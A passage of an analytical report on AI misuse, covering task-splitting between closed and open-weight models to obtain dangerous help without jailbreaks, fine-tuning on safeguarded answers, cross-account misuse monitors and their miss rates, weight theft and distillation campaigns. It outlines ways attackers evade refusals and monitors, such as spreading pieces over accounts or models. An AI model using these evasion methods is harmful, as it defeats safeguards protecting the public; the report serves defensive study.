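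Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the model adds nothing to what attackers can do without it.

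This score applies the minimum-cost rule, so a new open-weight model can immediately reduce the severity of jailbreaks in closed models. A jailbreak that let attackers build browser exploits with Fable 5 would have scored higher in July than in September, when they could use GLM-5.3 instead. The score would mislead people who took a drop to mean less danger, since attackers would have become more capable. Companies could avoid this by reporting the baseline alongside the score.

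Assessors also have to decide when an alternative is good enough. GLM-5.3 can do some of what Fable 5 can, but less reliably, and it may need more runs or more expert help. Anthropic's draft lowers a jailbreak's score if it produces many useless results, because the attacker must supply the judgement to sort them. The same reasoning should apply to the alternative, so an open-weight model that succeeds once in ten attempts shouldn't reduce a jailbreak's score to zero if the jailbroken model succeeds nearly every time.

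### Disaster or acceleration

People who agree that open-weight models are catching up still disagree about how much harm will follow. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that the model's abilities would spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, while Z.ai's restrictions on GLM-5.3 were temporary.

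Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, thought these fears were exaggerated. He argued in early autumn that GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for over a month, had reached the level of Mythos Preview, and that little seemed to have changed. He thought that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, attacks would have increased, but that this would have accelerated existing trends rather than caused a sudden change in kind.

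A run of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October", then made Lambert less confident. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it, and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for what is coming. He expects an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry has to change how it works. He also notes that an exploit is only part of an attack. In the Firefox case, an attacker would still have to set up the malicious page and get people to visit it.

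A month without a visible disaster is weak evidence of safety, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not discover a break-in for months. The wave of disclosures is also hard to interpret, since defenders who report flaws add to the count. The dispute is largely about how much of an attack's cost came from work that models can now do. GLM-5.3 makes attacks far cheaper if most of the cost was in finding and exploiting flaws, and lowers the cost much less if most of it is in choosing victims, staying hidden and collecting the money.

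The two sides also disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Axios reports that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an "open shield" and said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can be used to stop millions. Papadatos of SaferAI replied, in The Next Web's account, that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Even Anthropic acknowledges that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems, despite the high bypass rates it found. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on the target. Mozilla can fix a browser flaw within days, but many organisations run old software that nobody updates.

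Commercial interests affect both sides. Lawfare cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. But Z.ai and Hugging Face depend on open models being available. The Firefox experiment is useful here because Epoch sells neither kind of model, and its team explicitly made no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

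### Relaxing safeguards when rivals have none

If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a developer may ask why it should keep safeguards that also block honest users. Some companies have allowed for this in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

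Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause. If another company passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

The minimum-cost rule supports such clauses when the alternative is an open-weight model that does the job equally well. Nobody can recall the weights, so the closed model's safeguards on that task will matter again only if the open route gets more expensive for some other reason. But a rival can fix a poorly protected closed model. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards because Grok was cheap to jailbreak, and SpaceXAI then strengthened Grok, OpenAI's model could become the cheapest route.

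A developer that wants to remove costly safeguards also has an incentive to conclude that its rivals have caught up, and the lag measurements leave room for judgement. In July, AISI could have said that GLM-5.2 was four months behind or nearly seven, depending on the test. A developer should therefore compare models on the task it plans to unblock, including how often each one succeeds and how much skill the user needs. Matching an overall score isn't enough, because a model's abilities can vary between similar tasks. GLM-5.3, for example, could break into Firefox but not Chrome.

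## Experiments that get dangerous help without a jailbreak

An attacker who needs a closed model can sometimes avoid triggering its refusals and filters by sending only requests that look harmless. Researchers have got dangerous help from several closed models this way, and on some of the best-defended models it worked better than jailbreaking.

### Splitting a task between models

Many harmful tasks combine hard parts that look harmless with harmful parts that are easy. An attacker can give the hard parts to a strong closed model and the rest to a weak open-weight model that doesn't refuse. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this on 300 programming tasks that called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Neither model succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone, because Claude 3 Opus refused and Llama 2 70B usually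 wasn't good enough, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Both models are long out of date, but using a better model in either role generally raised the success rate.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argued in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that most safety tests were too easy to show whether a strong model added anything. They generated thousands of biology questions and kept 50 that safety-trained models refused, weak models usually got wrong, and strong models with fewer refusals could answer. An open-weight model with only 7 billion parameters split up each question, sent the parts to the strong model, and combined the answers. It could send at most 12 requests per question, which would cost an attacker very little.

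| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak tested | Correct with the best splitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting had its largest advantage on GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. On the Claude and Gemini models, an attacker would have done about as well or better with a jailbreak. This matches the minimum-cost rule, which predicts that splitting becomes the easier route once a developer has made jailbreaking hard enough.

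However, the 50.6% overstates GPT-5's contribution. The questions were multiple-choice, and the small model got about 30% right when it did all the work itself, so GPT-5 added about 20 percentage points. With a better open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5's help made no difference. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without it, though Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the score to 85%. Splitting is therefore most useful to attackers while open-weight models are well behind closed ones.

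More recent models vary widely. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tried to get nine closed models to produce the components of a petrol bomb and of a phishing kit, which steals passwords through a fake login page. An attempt succeeded if it produced at least half of the components. Attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when the researchers put everything in one prompt, 26% when they spread it over one conversation, and 37.4% when they used separate conversations. But splitting the request made no meaningful difference to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced none of the petrol bomb's components under any condition. Some developers may already have made this route harder, at least for these two goals.

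### Measuring what harmless answers give away

A test that checks each answer for forbidden content will miss this kind of misuse. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measured how much an attacker learned from a whole series of answers. They used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, and compared the probability that the attacker's model gave to the right answer before and after it questioned a guarded model. They defined the leaked information as

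leakage = p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before))

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become. The multiplier in front reduces the score if the attacker still doesn't believe the right answer. For example, confidence increases ninefold both from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9%, but only the first attacker has learned anything useful. With natural logarithms, the first case scores 1.98 and the second 0.02.

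In biology, splitting leaked an average of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard automated jailbreak. A safety filter raised 0.34 flags per splitting attack and 1.15 per jailbreak, although a typical attack involved six exchanges. Splitting also leaked more than the jailbreak in chemistry, but for one of the two attacking models the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Glukhov and colleagues also proved that a host can't guarantee a limit on such leaks without making its model less useful to honest users. For example, a host could return blank answers at random, more often when the answer might reveal more, but some of those blanks would go to students and chemists. The loss to honest users presumably depends on how much the dangerous knowledge in a field overlaps with the ordinary knowledge.

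### Training on harmless answers

An attacker who splits tasks has to go back to the closed model for each new one. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested a small, targeted form of distillation that removes this need. They collected a closed model's answers to about 5,000 harmless chemistry questions and used them to train open-weight models that had already lost their refusals. They then compared the models on eight chemical weapons tasks and calculated

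share of gap recovered = (trained model − original open-weight model) / (closed model − original open-weight model)

After training on a closed model's answers, the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B recovered 39% of the gap between it and a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training on chemistry textbooks or its own answers gave little or no benefit, so the improvement came from the closed model's answers. With answers from the newer Claude Opus 4, Llama recovered 71% of the same gap. A new closed model can therefore make existing open-weight models more dangerous even if nobody jailbreaks it.

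The answers came to 9.7 million tokens. At an assumed $15 per million, they would cost under $150. A lone novice could afford that but would also need to know how to train a model.

Safeguards helped somewhat. Llama recovered 51% of the gap when the team trained it on harmful answers and 34% with comparable harmless ones, so withholding the harmful answers cut the gain by a third. The team also tried a demonstration system protected by Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. It refused 99.92% of their original chemistry questions, even though those were harmless, but they still collected about 4,000 answers by asking other harmless questions. After training on those answers, Llama recovered 49% of the gap to that system, about the same as with answers from the unprotected model.

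Nobody carried out the chemistry. An AI model graded the answers, and it agreed with human experts 88% of the time about which of two answers was better, but detected only about half of the errors that the team planted. One wrong step can ruin a synthesis, so recovering 39% of the gap in scores may not take an attacker 39% of the way to a weapon. The models tested are also old, and attackers can now download models much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These results don't show how much of its remaining gap a model like GLM-5.3 could recover.

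### Fine-tuning services

A customer fine-tuning service lets an attacker train the closed model itself. Kaunismaa and colleagues cite studies by Halawi and colleagues (2024) and Davies and colleagues (2025) that used this access to remove a closed model's safeguards.

The obvious control is to screen the examples that customers supply. This should stop someone who uploads openly harmful material, but the chemistry experiment suggests that screening has limits, because the model became better at harmful tasks after training only on harmless examples. Qi and colleagues also found in 2024 that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training even when the customer doesn't intend it.

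A provider therefore also needs to test the model after training. It can withdraw a model that fails, because the altered weights stay on its own computers.

### What scaffolds add

A scaffold can divide a large job into pieces that a weaker model can handle. This has worked well for finding software flaws. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an intruder run code remotely. Clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* reports that the security company AISLE found the same flaw a week later with GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model, for under $100. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that its scaffold also found the flaw repeatedly with other models, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

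AISLE has a commercial interest in this result, but it published the scaffold, so others can check it. clearbluejar ran the scaffold with two open-weight models on about 50 files. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first. A repeat run found it, but among so many false reports that a user could easily overlook it. Someone without the skill to sort the reports would gain much less from the scaffold than an expert would.

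*Needles and haystacks*, from the security company Semgrep, reports tests in which models got less help. Given the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, the best open-weight model missed it in seven of eight attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the right function in seven of eight, but only after naming a wrong one. All three closed models tested recognised the flaw when they saw just the relevant function. Much of a scaffold's value probably comes from pointing the model at one small piece of code at a time.

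A known flaw is easier to find again because the tester knows what counts as success. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) provides better evidence because it describes finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Its bug-finding workflow was built on an open-source scaffold called IronCurtain and used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1. It concludes that the ability lies in the scaffold as well as in the most advanced models. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* similarly found that a small open-weight model on a laptop could match much larger cloud models in the approximate number of flaws reported in two apps, "but only with the right scaffolding". The number of reports doesn't show how many were correct.

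A good scaffold also helps closed models, so it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap in general. But an attacker who needs only one flaw doesn't need a better model once a cheap one can find it. Estimates of the capability lag that use a basic scaffold may therefore overstate how long closed models' safeguards protect people from automated bug-finding. Turning flaws into working attacks can still be hard, as GLM-5.3's failure against Chrome suggests.

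### Whether splitting a task takes expertise

An attacker can split a plan into harmless pieces only if they know what the pieces are, and someone who knows that may not need much help. Isak and Dressman had experts divide the tasks, so their 37.4% success rate applies to a knowledgeable attacker and is weak evidence of how a novice would do.

Other experiments had a model split up the task. The 7-billion-parameter model in the 2025 biology test could not answer most of the test questions itself, but it could ask GPT-5 useful questions about them. Some of the same researchers later ran a test with hacking challenges, reported in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved none of the challenges alone. It solved 37–40% when it directed copies of GPT-5.2 that saw only their own part of the work,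 so directing the work evidently took less skill than doing it.

But both tests made the director's job easier than it would be in a real attack. The biology questions came with a list of possible answers. In the hacking challenges, a tool periodically checked whether the task was solved, so the model knew when to keep trying. Many real intruders get similar feedback because they can see whether a break-in worked, but someone planning a biological weapon may learn only much later that a piece is missing or wrong.

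The need for expertise therefore seems to protect people better in biology and chemistry than in computer security. This protection may not last even in biology, because one expert can write software that splits tasks and share it with novices.

### Monitoring across conversations and accounts

A host might catch a split task if it looks at the pieces together. The standard monitor in Brown and colleagues' 2026 test checked one conversation at a time. It caught nearly every attack that stayed within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts.

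The team built a monitor that gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from all accounts. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Few requests reach this last step, so about 99% of traffic is barely delayed. The monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor.

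The table compares this monitor with others that look only at one user's history. "Wrong flags" is the share of the monitor's warnings that were mistaken, and "harmless conversations refused" is the share of all harmless conversations that it blocked.

| Test | What the monitor judges together | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues (2025) | One user's most suspicious requests | 90% | 81–87% wrong flags |
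| Isak and Dressman, standard monitor | One conversation | 45% | 4% wrong flags |
| Isak and Dressman, Magnet | All the components one user has obtained | 75% | about 5% wrong flags |
| Brown and colleagues (2026), standard monitor | One conversation | 55% | 1.5% of harmless conversations refused |
| Brown and colleagues (2026), new monitor | Similar requests from all accounts | 66% | 1.5% of harmless conversations refused |

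The 2025 monitor looks much worse than Magnet partly because its test was harder. Even its "harmless" requests came from questions about hazardous biology, whereas many of Magnet's came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Judging each request alone would have been even worse, with over 98% of flags wrong when one request in 100 was harmful.

Magnet records which parts of a known attack a user has obtained and raises a flag when the user has enough of them. Repeating a request or adding harmless conversations doesn't remove anything from the record. But experts have to list the parts of each attack in advance, so Magnet can't detect an attack that nobody has thought of.

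Magnet's 5% would also rise sharply in real use, because attackers are rare. If half of the test cases were attacks, its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of innocent users. Among 100,000 users of whom 100 were attackers, it would catch 75 attackers and flag about 3,600 innocent people. The 2026 monitor has the same problem. With it, a service that handles a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse nearly 15,000 of them and still miss a third of the attacks. At these rates, a closer review or an identity check would be a more sensible response to a flag than an immediate ban.

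The 66% figure comes from simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and real services probably have many more harmless ones. The new monitor's advantage shrank as the harmless share grew. Six testers who knew exactly how the monitor worked attacked it for two months, using over 1,100 user IDs, and the team used the findings to improve it. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak on different accounts. A determined attacker could still hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

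*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts, some of which were split tasks. The better monitors had a 95% chance of rating a random split task as more suspicious than a random harmless one, but all of them were poor at identifying where the harm began. Such a monitor might detect an attack too late to stop it but still help a host ban the attacker afterwards.

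Monitoring that takes less compute would let hosts check every step of a long task as it happens. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that reads a model's internal calculations. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in cyber tasks, while a separate language model reading the text caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts. The probe slowed the model's output by only 0.6%. It doesn't link activity across accounts, but it could supply better suspicion scores to a monitor that does.

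### Identity checks and usage limits

Monitors that follow one user, such as Magnet, fail if the attacker uses a new account for each piece of the task. Identity checks make this more expensive. If a replacement account cost $200, an invented price, spreading a task over ten accounts would cost $2,000, which is more than a lone novice has on RAND's scale. Stolen accounts could cost much less.

Usage limits look less promising. The attacker in the 2025 biology test needed at most 12 requests per question. In the chemistry experiment, performance on some tasks stopped improving after about 500 training answers, and a busy student might ask that many questions in a few months. A limit low enough to stop such attackers would also stop many ordinary customers. Usage limits could still slow attackers who want 10,000 answers, since performance on other tasks kept improving up to that number.

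Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest vetting people before giving them access to a model's scientific abilities, which would extend trusted access from computer security to science. Vetting may be needed only in a fairly narrow field, because training on subjects further from the target recovered only 7–17% of the gap.

All these controls depend on one company seeing enough of the attack. Isak and Dressman point out that an attacker could send each piece to whichever model is least likely to recognise it as harmful, though they didn't test this. If different companies hosted those models, they would have to share information about suspicious customers to connect the pieces.

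## Theft, insiders and mass copying of models

Someone who has a model on their own computer doesn't need to disguise requests to it. A thief can take the weights by breaking into the developer's systems or through an insider, and can then use the whole model unmonitored. A rival company can instead distil a closed model by collecting its answers in bulk and training its own model on them. This produces only a partial copy but requires no break-in, and American companies say Chinese companies now do it on a huge scale.

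### What stealing weights takes

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, most of them from AI companies, the security industry and government. The experts rated how likely each of RAND's five classes of attacker would be to succeed with each of 38 methods against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand one class of attacker.

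SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professionals who don't put much effort into any one target. SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders. SL4 should stop most operations by leading state hacking teams, and SL5 should stop even those that a leading state treats as a top priority.

The first two levels are mainly good ordinary practice, such as prompt software updates and keeping the weights only on servers. At SL3, a company gives fewer people access to the weights and makes them work through software designed to prevent copying. At SL4, it isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

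Limits on outgoing data work because model weights are so large. RAND put the biggest models in the terabytes. If a company capped outgoing data at one megabyte a second, an invented figure, a thief would need about 12 days to get one terabyte out, which would give the company time to notice. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind. It did not claim that its security would hold against a determined state.

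RAND's experts rated the methods without pricing them, and RAND warned that prices can be misleading. In its example, a flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state can use the same flaw and hackers against many targets, so attacking one more costs it much less than the full price.

The experts thought eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for states. Others are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. A criminal group may therefore be able to steal a model from a developer with poor security, and theft is limited to states only once the developer has blocked the cheap methods. The ratings date from 2024, and attackers can now use models such as GLM-5.3 to build exploits, so smaller groups may be able to use some methods that were beyond them then.

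Theft also takes time. On RAND's scale a state's operation can last a year, while open-weight models have recently matched closed ones on cyber tasks within four to seven months. A state that started planning when a model came out might not get the weights until an equally good open-weight model was available. Theft makes more sense for a state that is already inside the developer's network and can take each new model as it appears, or that wants a model the developer hasn't released.

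### Known leaks

RAND knew of one case, or arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model had leaked. In March 2023, copies of Meta's LLaMA spread online about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

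Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in. Better security on the developers' own computers probably would not have prevented either one, because other people already had copies. The LLaMA leak also made little lasting difference to what attackers could get, since Meta published the stronger Llama 2 that July for anyone to download.

The public list of thefts is probably incomplete, because successful spies don't disclose what they took. Many national security experts told RAND that, of the operations they knew the best-resourced states had carried out, the vast majority had never become public. So a short list is weak evidence that states haven't stolen model weights.

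### The Ding case

The case of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, shows how little an insider may need to spend. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said that Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer in December 2023, shortly before leaving Google. By then, a Chinese technology company had offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and Ding had founded another company in China.

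The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. They could help someone train models, but they were not a finished model that an attacker could run.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand for now. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network.

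On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered restitution of about $189,000. The maximum was ten years for each count. The judge had described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet the uploads went on for a year at one of the world's largest technology companies.

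An insider like Ding spends almost no money and mainly risks getting caught. If insiders respond to that risk as hijackers did to airport checkpoints, monitoring what staff copy will deter them more than longer prison sentences would. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant danger, and a company at SL2 has no specific protection against them.

Weights are easier to protect from insiders than the kind of secrets Ding took, because very few engineers need to copy the weights and nobody can memorise them. Many engineers need to know how a company trains its models, and one of them can leave with a model's basic design memorised.

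### The distillation campaigns

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic says its terms of service don't allow rivals to copy Claude this way, and it doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude too, in a letter to US lawmakers that Lawfare describes. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave more and larger counts.

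| Disclosed | Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | not given | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
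| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. The growth is still striking, unless Anthropic got better at detecting the traffic.

Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses and other data attached to the requests, which in some cases matched particular employees. It caught MiniMax's campaign while the copying was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training.

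The largest campaign would have cost about $4.5 million if its 151 million answers averaged 2,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens. The real figure could be several times higher, because long coding tasks use many more tokens, or lower, because distillers share subscriptions and use stolen accounts. Training a frontier model from scratch would probably still cost far more.

### Replies and government action

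A jury heard the evidence against Ding, but the distillation claims are still allegations, many of them from a company that competes with the accused. Other American companies have made similar claims. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

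When Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Fortune (2026) contrasted Anthropic's complaint with the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Neither response addresses the claim that the companies used thousands of fake accounts.

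The US government sided with Anthropic in a White House memo of 23 April, which accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International reports that the administration planned to share information with AI companies and was exploring ways to hold the copiers accountable. Lawfare doubted that this would worry Chinese developers. Anthropic says Alibaba's spring campaign started the day before the memo and continued for six weeks after it.

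ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026) reports that the Senate was weighing a stronger measure, a blacklist for Chinese companies caught illegally accessing American AI technology to build rival products. It also reports that Alibaba's shares fell 4.8% in Hong Kong after Anthropic accused it in June. Penalties like these could work better against distillers than against most people who misuse AI, because a large company has a reputation, investors and foreign customers to lose.

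In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

### How much distillation explains

The agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. If they are right, much of the progress in open-weight models depends on closed models, and American companies could slow that progress by protecting their models' answers from being copied.

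However, the advisory's dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled a dozen models to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their developers released that August and September. DeepSeek may have used those two models' answers to train later models, but it couldn't have used them for the original R1, which made the company famous. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's overall AI sector.

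Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is another uncertain case. Axios reported that researchers at Graphistry tested the model and suggested it might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. The agencies later said that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5's output and had also used Claude Opus. This supports Graphistry's suspicion but doesn't show which of Z.ai's models used the data.

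Anthropic says Z.ai used 273 fraudulent accounts to collect Opus 4.8's reasoning over ten days in June. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the collected reasoning probably came too late to affect that model much. Z.ai could have used it for GLM-5.3, which followed in August.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building attacks on Chrome, but probably not by copying it. The public couldn't use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil it. Z.ai could have learned from GPT-5.5 instead, which scored about the same as GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cyber index. Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

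Copying a strong model doesn't necessarily produce an equally strong one. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 still fell well short of the strongest American models in AISI and CAISI's simulated network attack. Fable 5's classifiers may be part of the reason, because they block most offensive cyber work and keep it out of the answers a distiller can collect.

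Anthropic argues that this protection is limited. It says its own research shows a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects, because better reasoning helps with nearly everything. In the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, answers on more distant subjects helped much less, which suggests a smaller effect. But that experiment used thousands of answers, while these campaigns collected millions.

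Distillation probably helps open-weight developers follow more quickly and cheaply, and the size of the campaigns suggests they find it valuable. The claim that it is the core of their work is unproven. If American companies managed to cut off most of the copying, that would be a better test. The capability lag should then grow within a few months if the agencies are right.

### Who pays and who benefits

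A state that steals weights gets all of a model's abilities at once and escapes the host's classifiers, monitoring and bans. It can remove the refusals for a few thousand dollars, judging by what Anthropic spent on GLM-5.3. RAND points out that it then needs only computing power and the model's basic design, which it may be able to work out from the weights.

A state that steals model weights has good reason to keep them to itself. If it does, the cheapest route for criminals and lone novices doesn't change. They benefit from the theft only if someone leaks the weights, as happened with LLaMA.

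A company that distils a closed model often publishes the result because it wants developers to use it. The company has already paid for the accounts, the answers and the training, so attackers pay only to run the published model. If that model can do what they want, they no longer need to jailbreak the closed one. Publication lowers attackers' costs far more than a secret theft by a state would, even if the company has no interest in helping them.

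### Controls on copying

Refusal training does little against theft or distillation. A thief can remove it from stolen weights. A distiller mostly asks for help with coding, data analysis and reasoning, which the developer wants its model to give. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to the distilled copy.

The host has a better chance of noticing the volume and repetition of a distiller's requests. The sooner it detects them and bans the accounts, the more accounts the distiller has to buy, and identity checks raise the price of each one. Alibaba's spring campaign made about 1,150 exchanges per account. At $200 per account, the invented price used earlier, its 25,000 accounts would have cost $5 million, which Alibaba could easily afford. If Anthropic had banned every account after 100 exchanges, the same campaign would have needed 288,000 accounts, at a cost of nearly $58 million.

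Bans have not yet been fast enough to stop mass copying. At its peak, Alibaba's summer campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or over 800 per account. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Many distillers use proxy services, which resell access through large numbers of fake accounts. Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillers' requests with requests from unrelated customers.

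Distillers can also buy saved conversations from these resellers. Even a perfect detector of suspicious requests would miss this, because the original users made those requests for their own purposes. Stopping it requires cutting off the resellers' access altogether.

Developers can make their models' answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic, for example, hides Claude's full reasoning from customers because it is especially valuable to a distiller. One Chinese developer sent over 12,000 test requests to find ways of extracting it. Most failed, but the developer used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

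The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could spoil a distiller's training set without revealing that the host had noticed. It could also harm honest customers whom the host wrongly suspected, because they would notice a refusal but might rely on a slightly worse answer without knowing anything was wrong.

The agencies also want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see, since distillers spread their requests over several services. Anthropic has asked the government to clarify how antitrust law applies to this, according to ChinaTechNews, presumably because competitors can face legal trouble for coordinating.

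Restricting access to a model seems to have worked best so far. Anthropic found campaigns against its generally available models but none against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. However, a developer that keeps its strongest model from the public gives up most of the revenue and makes the weights more attractive to steal. An attacker then has to break in, recruit an insider or take over a vetted user's account, so the developer has to strengthen its security and staff vetting as it restricts access.

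## Tampering with a model that other people use

Unlike someone who steals a model's weights to use the model, an attacker who subverts a model wants other people to keep using it while it works against them, for example by leaking their files. A jailbreak doesn't achieve this, because it changes only the answers the attacker receives.

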